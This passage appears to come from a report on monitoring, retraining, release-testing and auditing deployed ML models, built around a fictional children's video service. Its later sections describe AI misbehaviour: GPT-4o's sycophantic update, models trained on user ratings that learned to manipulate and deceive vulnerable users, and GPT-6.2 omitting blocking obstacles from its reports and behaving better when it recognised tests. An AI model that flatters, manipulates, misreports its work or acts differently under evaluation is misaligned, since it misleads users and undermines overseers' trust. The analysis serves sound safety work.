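A test on hospital data came closer to normal use. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on patients admitted before 2018 to predict death within 14 days. Its performance barely changed in later half-years, and D3M raised few alarms. They then trained a second model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data. Its performance fell, and D3M detected this about as well as the best alternatives.

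The theory behind D3M assumes that the correct label for each input stays the same, that the new distribution is not too far from the old one, and that the original model is good. If the model is poor, its versions may disagree as much on old cases as on new ones. D3M may then detect a harmful shift hardly more often than it raises false alarms, and more data would not help.

The assumption about labels excludes concept drift. If a familiar thumbnail is now used for a violent video, every version of a thumbnail classifier will wrongly classify it as safe. A monitor that receives only thumbnails can't detect this, so a person or another model has to check the videos.

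### Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) continues the work on this distinction with CALD, a monitor for models that make predictions from tables. These models train once on millions of artificial tables, then use the labelled examples supplied with a new table to make predictions about it.

CALD briefly trains the last part of the model to contradict its own predictions on a new batch while staying correct on a small labelled set of familiar cases. If the new batch is also familiar, the two aims conflict, and the error on the labelled set stays high. If the batch is unfamiliar, the model can do both more easily and the error falls, so an unusually low error triggers the alarm.

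The researchers tested CALD on fourteen datasets, seven with a harmful shift and seven with a harmless one. They counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 points. Averaged over the datasets, CALD flagged 95 per cent of harmful batches and 43 per cent of harmless ones when applied to TabICL, the better of two models. Maximum mean discrepancy, a standard test for any difference between distributions, flagged 94 per cent of harmful batches and 83 per cent of harmless ones. CALD is more selective, but it still raises many unnecessary alarms. The researchers chose one setting for these results using data they knew had shifted, though they report similar average detection with a fixed setting.

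CALD can't avoid all such false alarms because it reacts to cases moving anywhere, whereas a model's accuracy changes only when cases move into or out of the region where it makes mistakes. The line between harmful and harmless change is also partly a choice. CALD nearly always flagged one banking dataset on which accuracy had fallen by 4.4 points. This counted as a false alarm in the evaluation, but an operator with a tolerance of 4 points would have wanted the alert. The method doesn't cover concept drift or pure label shift.

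*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes two other recent approaches. Amoukou and colleagues train a second model to estimate the first one's errors. Prinster and colleagues adjust to mild covariate shifts and classify harmful changes as either concept drift or extreme covariate shift. None of these methods includes a procedure for the operator to follow after an alarm.

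A few labels can replace some of these assumptions. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let a second model label many cases and use a small random sample of true labels to correct its mistakes. In the simplest version, the estimated error rate is

rate from automatic labels on many cases + (rate from true labels − rate from automatic labels on the small sample).

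The monitor raises an alarm only when a lower bound on the average error since monitoring began exceeds an upper bound on the original error plus a tolerance. The limit on false alarms holds no matter how often the operator checks or how good the automatic labels are.

The method was modestly faster than a monitor that used only true labels. In an image test with one true label and fifteen unlabelled images per step, the error passed the limit at step 600. The method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the label-only monitor at about step 800. A monitor with no true labels never raised one. In a test on a language model that answered questions, the error passed the limit at step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the label-only monitor at about step 530. By default, Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25 per cent chance of a false alarm at some point in the run, which is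 generous.

Averaging from the start also makes the method slow to detect a rise that follows a long healthy period. Suppose 0.5 per cent of recommendations are unsuitable during the first 100 days and 1 per cent after that, and the company tolerates a rise of 0.25 percentage points. The average since the first day reaches 0.75 per cent only after another 100 days. The company could restart the average every month, but each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm.

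### Healthy engagement, growing harm

Suppose that between January and June, uploaders on the fictional service learn to put familiar thumbnails on violent videos that hold children's attention. The classifier works from thumbnails and titles. The company also uses an automated judge, a model that analyses whole videos, to estimate how many of its recommendations are unsuitable. These are the invented readings:

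| Measure | January | June | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of thumbnails and titles | usual | unchanged | no |
| Uploads that the classifier blocks | 5.5% | 5.5% | no |
| Average error of watch-time forecasts | 1.1 min | 0.9 min | no |
| Daily viewing per child | 41 min | 44 min | no |
| Unsuitable recommendations, automated judge | 0.4% | 0.4% | no |
| Unsuitable recommendations, human reviewers | 0.5% | 1.0% | yes |

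The first two readings don't change because the classifier receives the same thumbnails and titles as before. D3M would raise no alarm for the same reason. The forecasts improve because the predictor has learned how long children watch the new videos. Daily viewing rises, so a manager who looked only at engagement would conclude that the service was doing well.

The automated judge has drifted too. In January it recognised 80 per cent of unsuitable videos, so it reported 0.4 per cent of recommendations as unsuitable when the true figure was 0.5. By June the violent videos use a style of animation missing from its training data, and it recognises only 40 per cent of them. The true figure has doubled to 1 per cent, but the judge still reports 0.4. The suitability classifier would be an even worse judge. It would report no unsuitable recommendations, because every recommended video has already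 scored below its threshold.

Human reviews can correct the judge's estimate, using the method of Zhang and colleagues. Suppose that in June reviewers watch a random 4,700 recommendations and find 43 unsuitable ones, or 0.91 per cent. The judge flags 15 of the same 4,700, or 0.32 per cent, and flags 0.40 per cent of all recommendations. The corrected estimate is 0.40 + (0.91 − 0.32), or about 1.0 per cent. This estimate stays unbiased even if the judge keeps getting worse, because each new sample measures the judge's current mistakes.

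A good judge also reduces the number of videos reviewers need to watch. If it flags 80 per cent of unsuitable videos and no suitable ones, reviewers can get the same precision from about a fifth as many videos as they would need without one. If it flags only 40 per cent, they need about three-fifths as many, so the company should plan to review more when its judge gets worse.

The sample must include videos that the judge rates as safe, because a company that sent reviewers only the flagged videos would never discover what the judge had missed. Papadamou and colleagues learned how much their classifier had missed only by checking videos that it had passed. The reviewers' standards can also change, as YouTube's rules did in 2017. The company can distinguish a change in the videos from a change in the reviewers by having them review some old videos again every few months, without telling them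 which videos are repeats.

### Is a statistical alarm the right thing to look for?

Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* that deployed models fail because the environment no longer matches the assumptions made in training, which they call "contextual misalignment", and not because of statistical anomalies in the data. Their review covers 94 studies that use information beyond a model's inputs, predictions and labels.

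They give the example of a website that predicts which customers will leave. Its operators get an alert that younger users are visiting fewer pages. The cause of the alert could be an advertising campaign aimed at older shoppers, a competitor's sale or a corrupted data format, and each would need a different response, as with the video service.

In a longer example, the same website suddenly sends 22 per cent more special offers to customers predicted to leave. The engineers check the age of the users, the holiday calendar and possible competitor campaigns, and find no explanation. They then trace the activity data to its source. An app update had started recording the length of each visit in a new field and left the old field blank for about 35 per cent of events. The pipeline discarded those visits, so active customers appeared inactive.

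The example supports the claim that engineers need context to explain an alert. It doesn't support giving up statistical monitoring, because the investigation began with a statistic, the 22 per cent rise in offers. For some purposes, a statistic is also useful before anyone knows the cause. If the share of unsuitable recommendations has doubled, the company knows that children are seeing more of them, even if it doesn't yet know why.

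The same four researchers have since developed a way to combine the two, described in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026). The pipeline records information about how it runs, such as whether each attempt to combine two tables succeeded. When something changes, engineers reproduce that change on old data with known labels and measure its effect on the model. They can also estimate how much performance a particular repair would restore.

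An experiment on predicting which subscribers would leave a music service shows why the source of a change in the data matters. It compared two existing ways of estimating a model's F1 score without new labels. Importance weighting gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones, which assumes that the population has changed. When users really had become less active, its estimate was off by 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming unchanged performance. When a failed table join had wrongly set users' activity to zero, it was off by 0.16, worse than the 0.09 for assuming unchanged performance. Optimal transport assumes that only the way the data is recorded has changed. Its estimate was off by 0.05 for the failed join and by 0.41 for the real change in behaviour.

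The researchers introduced the pipeline faults themselves, and in their main experiments they assumed that engineers had already identified each one, so real operators will have a harder time. The approach covers only the parts of the pipeline that keep the necessary records, and it can't reproduce a change in the world that has no counterpart in the old data. The video service could use it to measure how much a blank language field harms its classifier, but would still need people to watch the videos when a new style of violent animation appears.

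## Deciding when to retrain and what a new version must pass

When monitoring reveals a harmful change, the operator still has to decide whether a new version would help. Retraining costs money and can't fix a broken data pipeline, and any new version may get something wrong that the old one got right.

### Schedules, alarms and costs

Retraining on a fixed schedule, such as nightly or quarterly, is the easiest policy to run because staff know when a new version is due and can plan its tests. But the schedule doesn't change when new problems appear between updates. If the fictional video service updates its suitability classifier every quarter, a trick that uploaders discover in the first week can work for almost three months.

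An alarm-triggered policy calls for retraining when a measure of drift or performance crosses a limit. This can be faster than retraining on a fixed schedule, and it avoids the cost of a new version in a quarter when little has changed. But false alarms lead to unnecessary retraining, and the model isn't retrained when the alarm misses a change.

Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, proposes weighing the evidence of a change against the cost of acting on it. Let P be the probability that the world has changed, C the cost of a new version, including the risk that it breaks something, and B the loss from continuing with an outdated model. Keeping the old model costs P · B on average, so a new version is worth its price when

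P > C / B.

In Katz's example, a new version costs $1,000 and an outdated model loses $500 a day, so retraining pays if the model would otherwise stay outdated for more than two days. This assumes that the model is certainly outdated. If there is only a 50 per cent chance that it is, retraining pays on average only if an outdated model would otherwise stay in use for more than four days.

Whether to retrain depends heavily on what the operator counts as a loss. Suppose a new version of the suitability classifier costs $10,000, and the next scheduled one is 30 days away. If the operator counts only $500 a day in refunds to parents, B is $15,000, and it should retrain when P exceeds 67 per cent. If it also counts children's distress at $1,500 a day, B is $60,000, and the threshold falls to 17 per cent. The formula doesn't determine the figure for distress. Katz accepts that some organisations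 will never agree on such costs, but argues that writing them down at least makes the disagreement explicit.

Evidence of a change can arrive before any labels do. Katz describes a travel company whose model expects 60 per cent of bookings to have been made by 30 days before arrival. Travellers start booking later, and only 40 per cent have booked by then. If the company has 120 bookings at that point, the model forecasts a total of 200, but the real total will be 300. The company can see the change in booking dates weeks before it knows the final number.

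The cost rule holds only if retraining would solve the problem. Katz suggests checking this by training a small "shadow" model on recent data and comparing it with the deployed one. If the small model does much better, the world has changed and newer data will help. If both do badly, as they would on the deceptive thumbnails, the problem may be in the inputs, the labels or the pipeline.

### Recalibration, a lighter repair

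Recalibration leaves the model alone and converts its scores into more accurate probabilities, using recent labelled cases. It suits label shift. Suppose the classifier's scores were correct probabilities when 0.5 per cent of uploads were unsuitable, and the share then rises to 2 per cent. The odds that any given video is unsuitable rise by a factor of

(0.02/0.98) / (0.005/0.995) ≈ 4.06.

A video that scored 0.40 had odds of 0.67. The correction raises the odds to 2.71, a probability of 0.73. This is above the service's limit of 0.7, so the service should now block the video. The company has corrected its decisions without training a new classifier.

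Recalibration normally keeps the videos in the same order. If the classifier gives a violent video a lower score than a harmless cartoon, the violent video will still rank below the cartoon afterwards. Correcting that requires a different model.

### Experiments on retraining policies

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared four policies for updating a model, using 1,347,681 loans, about 20 per cent of which ended in default. They trained a model on loans from before 2010 and tested it on each year's loans from 2010 to 2018. One policy never changed the model, another recalibrated it every year, and a third retrained it every year on the previous three years of loans. The fourth left the model unchanged when drift was small, recalibrated it when drift was moderate and its probabilities had become inaccurate,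 and retrained it when drift was severe.

| Policy | Average AUROC | Average error in probabilities | Average change between years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 0.608 | 3.5 points | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrated yearly | 0.608 | 2.6 points | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrained yearly | 0.661 | 2.5 points | 0.031 | 45 |
| Triggered by drift | 0.641 | 3.2 points | 0.029 | 12 |

The researchers assumed that retraining costs 5 units and recalibration costs 1. The drift-triggered policy retrained once and recalibrated twice in nine years. That adds up to 7 units, so the reported total of 12 probably includes the first training run.

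As expected, recalibration improved the probabilities but not the ranking of borrowers. It also made results vary more from year to year, perhaps because each correction fitted one year's noise. The drift-triggered policy improved the ranking about 62 per cent as much as yearly retraining did, at roughly a quarter of the cost.

This is good evidence that retraining helped and weaker evidence for the trigger. Rahman and Tabassum tried 69 combinations of drift limits on the same nine years they used for the results, then picked the one with the steadiest performance within a budget. A lender in 2010 could not have done that. They also didn't test a schedule that retrained equally rarely, so the benefit may have come from a well-chosen year. And they assumed every default was known by the end of the year, although lenders learn of defaults after a delay.

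Katalay, Dimandja and Masakuna (2025), in *A Multi-Criteria Automated MLOps Pipeline for Cost-Effective Cloud-Based Classifier Retraining*, found a similar saving on seven datasets with simulated drift. Without retraining, the model's accuracy averaged 69 per cent. Three scheduled retrainings raised this to 75 per cent at a cost of 160.6, in units they don't explain. A trigger that combined six measures of drift and performance reached the same accuracy with an average of 1.4 retrainings and a cost of 108.1. Accuracy is a poor measure for some of these datasets. In one, the anomalies that the model had to find made up only 0.2 per cent of cases, so a model that found none would be 99.8 per cent accurate.

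Delayed labels make the decision harder, because the operator can't see whether its last update worked. Valli and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, tested this on records of 120,000 flights. Their model predicted which flights would arrive more than 15 minutes late. After each batch of 200 flights, a second algorithm used figures on drift and performance to decide whether to update the model or wait. The researchers rewarded this algorithm for better predictions and penalised it for updates and computing time.

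This learned policy achieved an F1 of 0.207 with about nine updates. A schedule that updated after every tenth batch scored 0.172, and an alarm that triggered an update after three high readings in a row scored 0.155. The learned policy used 88.3 per cent less computing time for updates than the schedule, but this saved only about two seconds. It also beat a schedule with equally rare updates, a comparison the loan study did not make. When labels arrived ten batches late, the learned policy made one fewer update on average and its F1 did not fall.

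However, none of these policies produced a useful model. About 17.5 per cent of the flights were late, so predicting that every flight would be late gives an F1 of about 0.30, higher than any policy achieved. The study also offers no usable comparison with a model that was never updated, because its results for that model are all zeros, even on a measure where a constant answer would score 0.5.

In a side experiment, Valli and Ji rewarded the algorithm for accuracy instead of F1. It made 169 updates instead of eight, and F1 fell from 0.229 to 0.181. A retraining policy optimises a proxy target, and a badly chosen target can make the policy update far too often.

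All three experiments assigned a cost to retraining, but none counted the cases that the old version handled correctly and its replacement got wrong. Such errors can affect many people when the product has hundreds of millions of users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The fullest account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

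ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI had updated several times since its launch in May 2024. For each update, engineers trained a base model on examples of good responses and then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses and training makes the highly scored ones more likely. The scores are based on several reward signals, such as whether a response is correct, safe and popular with users.

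The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial to OpenAI on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together, as an invented example shows. Suppose the main signal scores an honest response 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user approval scores them 0.6 and 0.9. With a weight of 0.7 on the main signal and 0.3 on approval, the honest response scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.62. One change that shifts the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 still leaves it ahead, by 0.72 to 0.66, so engineers who tested three such changes separately would find nothing wrong. Together, the three changes shift the weights to 0.4 and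 0.6, and the flattering response scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.68.

OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

The update passed its formal tests before release and did well in an A/B test, in which a small group of users got the new version while others kept the old one. But no release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI later called the decision "the wrong call".

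Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but The Decoder reports that the team responsible for the model's behaviour called the new version too sycophantic, and that managers approved it because users returned to it more often. In both accounts, people who had used the model noticed a problem, but the company gave more weight to favourable user data. Interconnects is more sympathetic to the company, noting that models often seem odd during development and that the company had to weigh these testers' impressions against perhaps hundreds of other signals.

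The A/B test was a weak check because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had added to training. A model trained on those ratings is likely to score well on them, whether or not its answers are better.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode. According to The Decoder, the restored version, from March, also had some problems with sycophancy.

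OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also said it would announce small updates. It had not announced this one.

### What models learn from approval

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate them instead of improving their answers. Flattery is a mild example of this. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models trained on ratings from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive.

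Even when only 2 per cent of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone else. An ordinary A/B test could easily miss this, because if a model manipulates half of the vulnerable users and nobody else, 99 per cent of users will see nothing wrong, and the manipulated ones may give it a thumbs-up. Further safety training, or a second model that filtered out bad responses, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The experiments show that models trained on user approval can learn to manipulate users, but not how often this happens in products, since real users may respond differently from simulated ones.

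### GPT-6.2: level on most tests, worse on two

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that they did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A user could then rely on a report that looked finished without knowing that some of the data was missing.

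OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Other software built on the same models doesn't automatically include those instructions. Early versions were also worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that this only partly solved the problem.

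An average over all the alignment tests could have hidden the omissions. OpenAI had a specific test for them, so it could report and reduce them, which it could not do for sycophancy in April 2025. But a test is less informative if the model recognises it and behaves better than usual. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than its predecessor, so Mowshowitz argues that similar scores may hide a decline.

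### How far deployed models now learn from use

According to OpenAI's published accounts, ChatGPT changes through separate releases. User ratings can influence the next version but don't immediately change the current one. Releases have become frequent. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. On 7 October it published test results for an update described in its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), and in November it released GPT-6.2, with versions numbered 6.1 in between.

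Continual learning is more established in other products. Katz notes that recommenders, advertising auctions and trading systems sometimes update with every batch of data, but gives no figures on how many do. Operators of systems that update this way have to decide how much the model should learn from each observation, rather than when to retrain it.

A chatbot's behaviour can also change without retraining, so an operator that tests only newly trained models will miss some changes. ChatGPT's memory feature uses information from earlier conversations, and OpenAI found that this made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. The new system prompt that OpenAI introduced on the Sunday night changed the model's behaviour for everyone within hours.

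### A release gate, step by step

A release gate is the set of tests that a new version must pass before it replaces the old one. The gate for the fictional service's suitability classifier could begin with the training data. Engineers would look for corrupted records, duplicates and labels on which reviewers disagree, and remove anything that uploaders planted to mislead the classifier. But a model can also learn the wrong thing from genuine records. These checks would not have removed the thumbs-up ratings from GPT-4o's training, because real users had given them. Anthropic research from October 2026 found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

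Next, the new version must correctly handle every case in a fixed set, such as violent videos that once reached children, because an average success rate can't guarantee that it will. If the set held 100 typical unsuitable videos and errors were independent, a classifier that blocked 98 per cent of such videos would block all 100 only 13 per cent of the time. The set should therefore contain clear cases that any acceptable version would block, including altered copies, since a simple list can block exact ones. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-6 Astra when it retested jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. A fixed set covers only known failures, and engineers may gradually fit the model to it.

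The company then compares the two versions separately for each language, format and age group. This would show whether a classifier had improved on English videos but got worse on Polish ones, though it would miss harm to a group that nobody thought to define. None of the three retraining experiments required good performance in every group as a condition of updating.

The new classifier can now run beside the old one on live uploads without affecting what children see. Reviewers need to watch only the videos on which the two disagree, because when they agree, they are both right or both wrong. If they disagree on 120 of 10,000 uploads, the review takes four hours at two minutes a video. Suppose the new version is right on 70 of these and the old one on the other 50. The new version makes 20 fewer errors, but the company should reject it if the 50 it got wrong include violent videos that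 the old one blocked.

Running both versions side by side doesn't reveal errors they share. It also can't show how people would respond to the new version, which matters more for the watch-time predictor because children choose only from the old predictor's recommendations. A chatbot's users might also have continued a conversation differently after a different reply. OpenAI's simulation for GPT-6 Astra used more than 54,000 tasks from the company's own use of Codex. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's tasks may differ from its customers'.

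Releasing a new version to a small share of users first tests how people respond to it in practice. Suppose the service has 100,000 children and gives 1,000 of them the new version for a week. Each day, the new version shows one child in 2,000 a violent video that the old version would have blocked. About three or four children in the trial will see one. If parents report only one case in ten, there is a 70 per cent chance that the company receives no reports. After full release, the same fault would affect 50 children a day. Reviewers should check what the trial group sees instead of waiting for complaints. A one-week trial can still miss harms that develop slowly, and uploaders may not adapt to the new classifier until everyone has it.

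Every test must use the version that the company will release. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that early testers of GPT-6.2 complained about unproductive loops and tasks that the models ended too soon. OpenAI believes that some testers missed last-minute improvements. Late changes may well improve a model, but they also make earlier test results, good or bad, less reliable.

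To be able to roll back if a fault appears after release, the company needs to keep the old model together with the threshold, input code and instructions that worked with it, and practise the switch beforehand. A rollback can't undo what children have already seen. The faulty version may also have affected the training data, so the nightly predictor could learn from the affected records even after the old classifier returns. The company should mark these records and decide whether to leave them out.

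### When keeping the old version is worse

Strict tests for new versions can leave an outdated model in use. The frozen loan model was worse at ranking borrowers than the one Rahman and Tabassum retrained every year, and many health care organisations kept Epic's original sepsis model for years after a better one was available. If OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.2 because of the two tests on obstacles, its customers would have kept a model that took more improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

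Delay also does harm when uploaders are exploiting a known weakness. At 90 violent videos a day, as in the deceptive thumbnails example, another 1,260 would get through during two weeks of testing. The company can act sooner by sending every upload with an affected thumbnail to a reviewer. Such emergency measures need their own quick tests, but they give engineers time to finish the full set.

The company should run the same tests on the old version as on the new one, using current cases. Otherwise, it might reject a new classifier for missing three videos in the must-not-fail set without knowing that the classifier already in use now misses eight. If neither is acceptable, choosing to keep the old one still exposes children to its errors, so the company may have to limit recommendations to videos that people have checked until a better version is ready.

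## When a changed system needs a new audit or approval

A release gate is the company's check on its own work. Parents and regulators may also want an outside audit of the service, but the audit report describes a version the company will soon replace.

### Testing, monitoring and auditing

Developers test a system, mostly before release, to decide whether a new version is good enough to deploy. They have full access to the model and its data. Operators monitor the live inputs and outputs while people are using the system, so that they can tell when something has changed. Auditors examine a system for people who can't check it themselves, such as regulators or parents. Those people can rely on the result only if the auditor is independent of the operator.

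The fictional video company is monitoring its system when its own reviewers watch 4,700 recommendations a month, but the same review is an audit if an independent body picks the videos, judges them by its own rules and reports to a regulator. Independence matters most in the choice of measures, because an auditor can object that a company's charts of viewing time don't measure suitability.

Auditors' access ranges from almost none to working in the operator's office. The researchers who simulated a toddler browsing YouTube had only the access any visitor has, so they could count disturbing videos but couldn't find out why YouTube recommended them. An auditor with the company's records could compare one version of the system with the next, but would depend on the company to provide complete records.

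### Is it still the system the auditor approved?

Suppose an auditor approved the video service in January, and the company has retrained its watch-time predictor on each of the hundred nights since. One could argue that the approval still holds as long as the system is the same, and judge whether it is the same by its weights, its intended purpose or its measured behaviour.

If the same system means the same weights (the model's parameters), the January approval expired after one night. This standard is too strict, because weights can change without affecting behaviour. If engineers swap two units in the same layer of a neural network, along with their connections, the file changes but every output stays the same. The standard is also too lax, because behaviour can change while the weights stay the same. If the company raises its blocking threshold from 0.7 to 0.8, a violent clip that scores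 0.74 gets through. OpenAI's new system prompt likewise changed ChatGPT's behaviour overnight.

Intended purpose has the opposite weakness, because it hardly ever changes. In the earlier example, a violent video overtook a harmless one at the eleventh retraining, but the service's purpose was still to recommend enjoyable and suitable videos to young children. ChatGPT also had the same purpose before and after the sycophantic update.

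Measured behaviour is closest to what parents care about, but small changes can add up. Suppose the company accepts a new version if its rate of unsuitable recommendations is at most 2 per cent higher than the previous version's, and each night's version raises the rate by 1 per cent. Every version passes, but after a hundred nights the rate has grown by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7, from 0.5 per cent of recommendations to about 1.35 per cent.

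The company could instead compare each version with January's, but it would still notice the change late. With 4,700 reviewed videos per period, it can reliably detect a doubling, which takes about seventy nights. No comparison covers behaviour that nobody measures, such as sycophancy in GPT-4o's April 2025 update.

All three standards fail because the approval depended on evidence rather than on the system's identity. It is more useful to ask whether that evidence still applies. To answer that, the auditor has to record what the evidence assumed: the inputs the models receive, the threshold, the children's ages, the kinds of video uploaders send and the range of behaviour the tests covered.

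### How long an audit's findings last

In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues tried to repeat earlier studies of what makes TikTok personalise a user's feed. Their software ran pairs of accounts that each scrolled through 250 videos per session, in four sessions about a day apart. The two accounts differed in only one factor: one was in another country, watched some videos for longer, liked some videos or followed some creators. The difference between their feeds indicated how much that factor affected personalisation.

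The earlier studies found that following a creator had the strongest effect, and that watching a video for longer had about as much effect as a like. In January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after the older of the two main studies, watching had the strongest effect, ahead of following. The earlier studies also found little extra effect from watching more than 75 per cent of a video, but in 2025, accounts that watched videos for four times their length saw a strong effect. The researchers repeated some of their own tests soon afterwards and reached the same conclusions, so the results were stable over short periods.

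Some of the older findings still held. About 36 per cent of recommended videos matched an account's interests, within the range of 30 to 50 per cent found earlier.

It is less clear that TikTok's algorithm changed. The researchers asked TikTok for their accounts' data under EU privacy law, and most of the likes and follows were missing. The recommender may never have received them, because the accounts used TikTok's website rather than its app. The earlier studies had flaws too, such as accounts that watched the videos they were supposed to like for less time than the others. The choice of measure also mattered. The feeds of two accounts that behaved identically were 10 per cent alike, compared with 35 per cent in the older study, which suggests that recommendations had become more varied. But another comparison in the same paper puts the similarity at 25 to 38 per cent.

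The repeat took about nine person-months. One earlier team's code was no longer available and another's was incomplete. TikTok's web pages changed several times during the study. TikTok banned five of the accounts before their runs ended and fifteen more afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers had to give up.

Mosnar and colleagues conclude that such findings often hold only in the short term. But they measured only twice, more than three years apart, so they can't tell whether a finding stopped holding after a month or after three years. The study therefore doesn't give a safe interval between audits. It does show that a yearly audit is hard to interpret if the method changes each time, because a different result could come from a new algorithm, new videos or a new way of counting. Auditors can reduce this problem by keeping their code and the list of videos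 they saw, and by running the old method alongside the new one for a year.

A yearly audit can also miss temporary faults. Suppose the video service has a fault that lasts 30 days, and an auditor examines the live service for two weeks a year. If the timing is random, the probability that the two periods overlap is (30 + 14)/365, or about 12 per cent. Stored copies of past versions and a record of what children were shown would make the auditor much more likely to find the fault.

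### Changes that the FDA authorises in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, had to decide what to do about devices that keep changing. Manufacturers of AI devices may need to adjust them repeatedly, and as Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025) explains, they might otherwise have to apply for approval before every change. Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a reissue of a text from December 2024. The official notice of the earlier version, by the FDA (2024), names the three parts of a plan:

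- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make. It also covers whether they will happen automatically, and whether every copy of the device will change in the same way.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it, including the scores that a new version must reach.
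- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

Combined effects need their own assessment, as the GPT-4o update showed.

A change falls outside the plan if the plan doesn't list it or if it gives the device a new intended use. If a listed change fails the protocol's tests, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application. The statute also limits how far small changes can accumulate. Manufacturers often get a new device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to an older one, and they may compare it only with the version of the older device that the FDA originally authorised, not one later changed under a plan.

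The FDA would not regulate the video service, which isn't meant to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. If the company did have to write such a plan, it could state in the description that the predictor retrains every night on the last 90 days of viewing, with the same inputs and the same target. The protocol would contain the release gate. The plan would not cover extending the service to teenagers, and it would cover replacing watch time with survey answers only if it listed that change.

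The plan would have kept the violent video off the top of the screen only if the protocol had included a limit on unsuitable recommendations. If it had limited only the error of the watch-time forecasts, every nightly version would have passed. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) expects these plans to be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve over time. For those devices, the protocol largely replaces the regulator's review of each new version, so an omission from it can affect hundreds of releases.

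### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires a conformity assessment before anyone puts a high-risk system on the market. This is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after the system's release that meets the following condition:

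not foreseen or planned in the first assessment AND (affects compliance with the requirements OR alters the intended purpose).

Article 43(4) adds an exemption for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

This resembles the American plan but differs in who checks it. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before approving it. For most of the high-risk uses that the AI Act lists, the provider does the conformity assessment itself, so it may be the only party that has examined its list of permitted changes.

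The Act's high-risk rules would not apply to the video service either, because the list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing, but not video recommendations. A separate ban on AI that exploits children's vulnerability in harmful ways could apply in an extreme case, but it involves no approval that an update could invalidate. The table nevertheless assumes that both laws apply to the service and that its plan and documentation cover nightly retraining.

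| What happens | FDA-style plan | AI Act, if the service were high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor retrains within the documented limits | No new application | No new assessment |
| A nightly version exceeds those limits | The company can't release it under the plan | The exemption doesn't apply; a new assessment if compliance suffers |
| The company extends the service to teenagers | New application | New assessment, unless the first one foresaw it |
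| Uploaders find a new trick and the company changes nothing | No new application | No new assessment |

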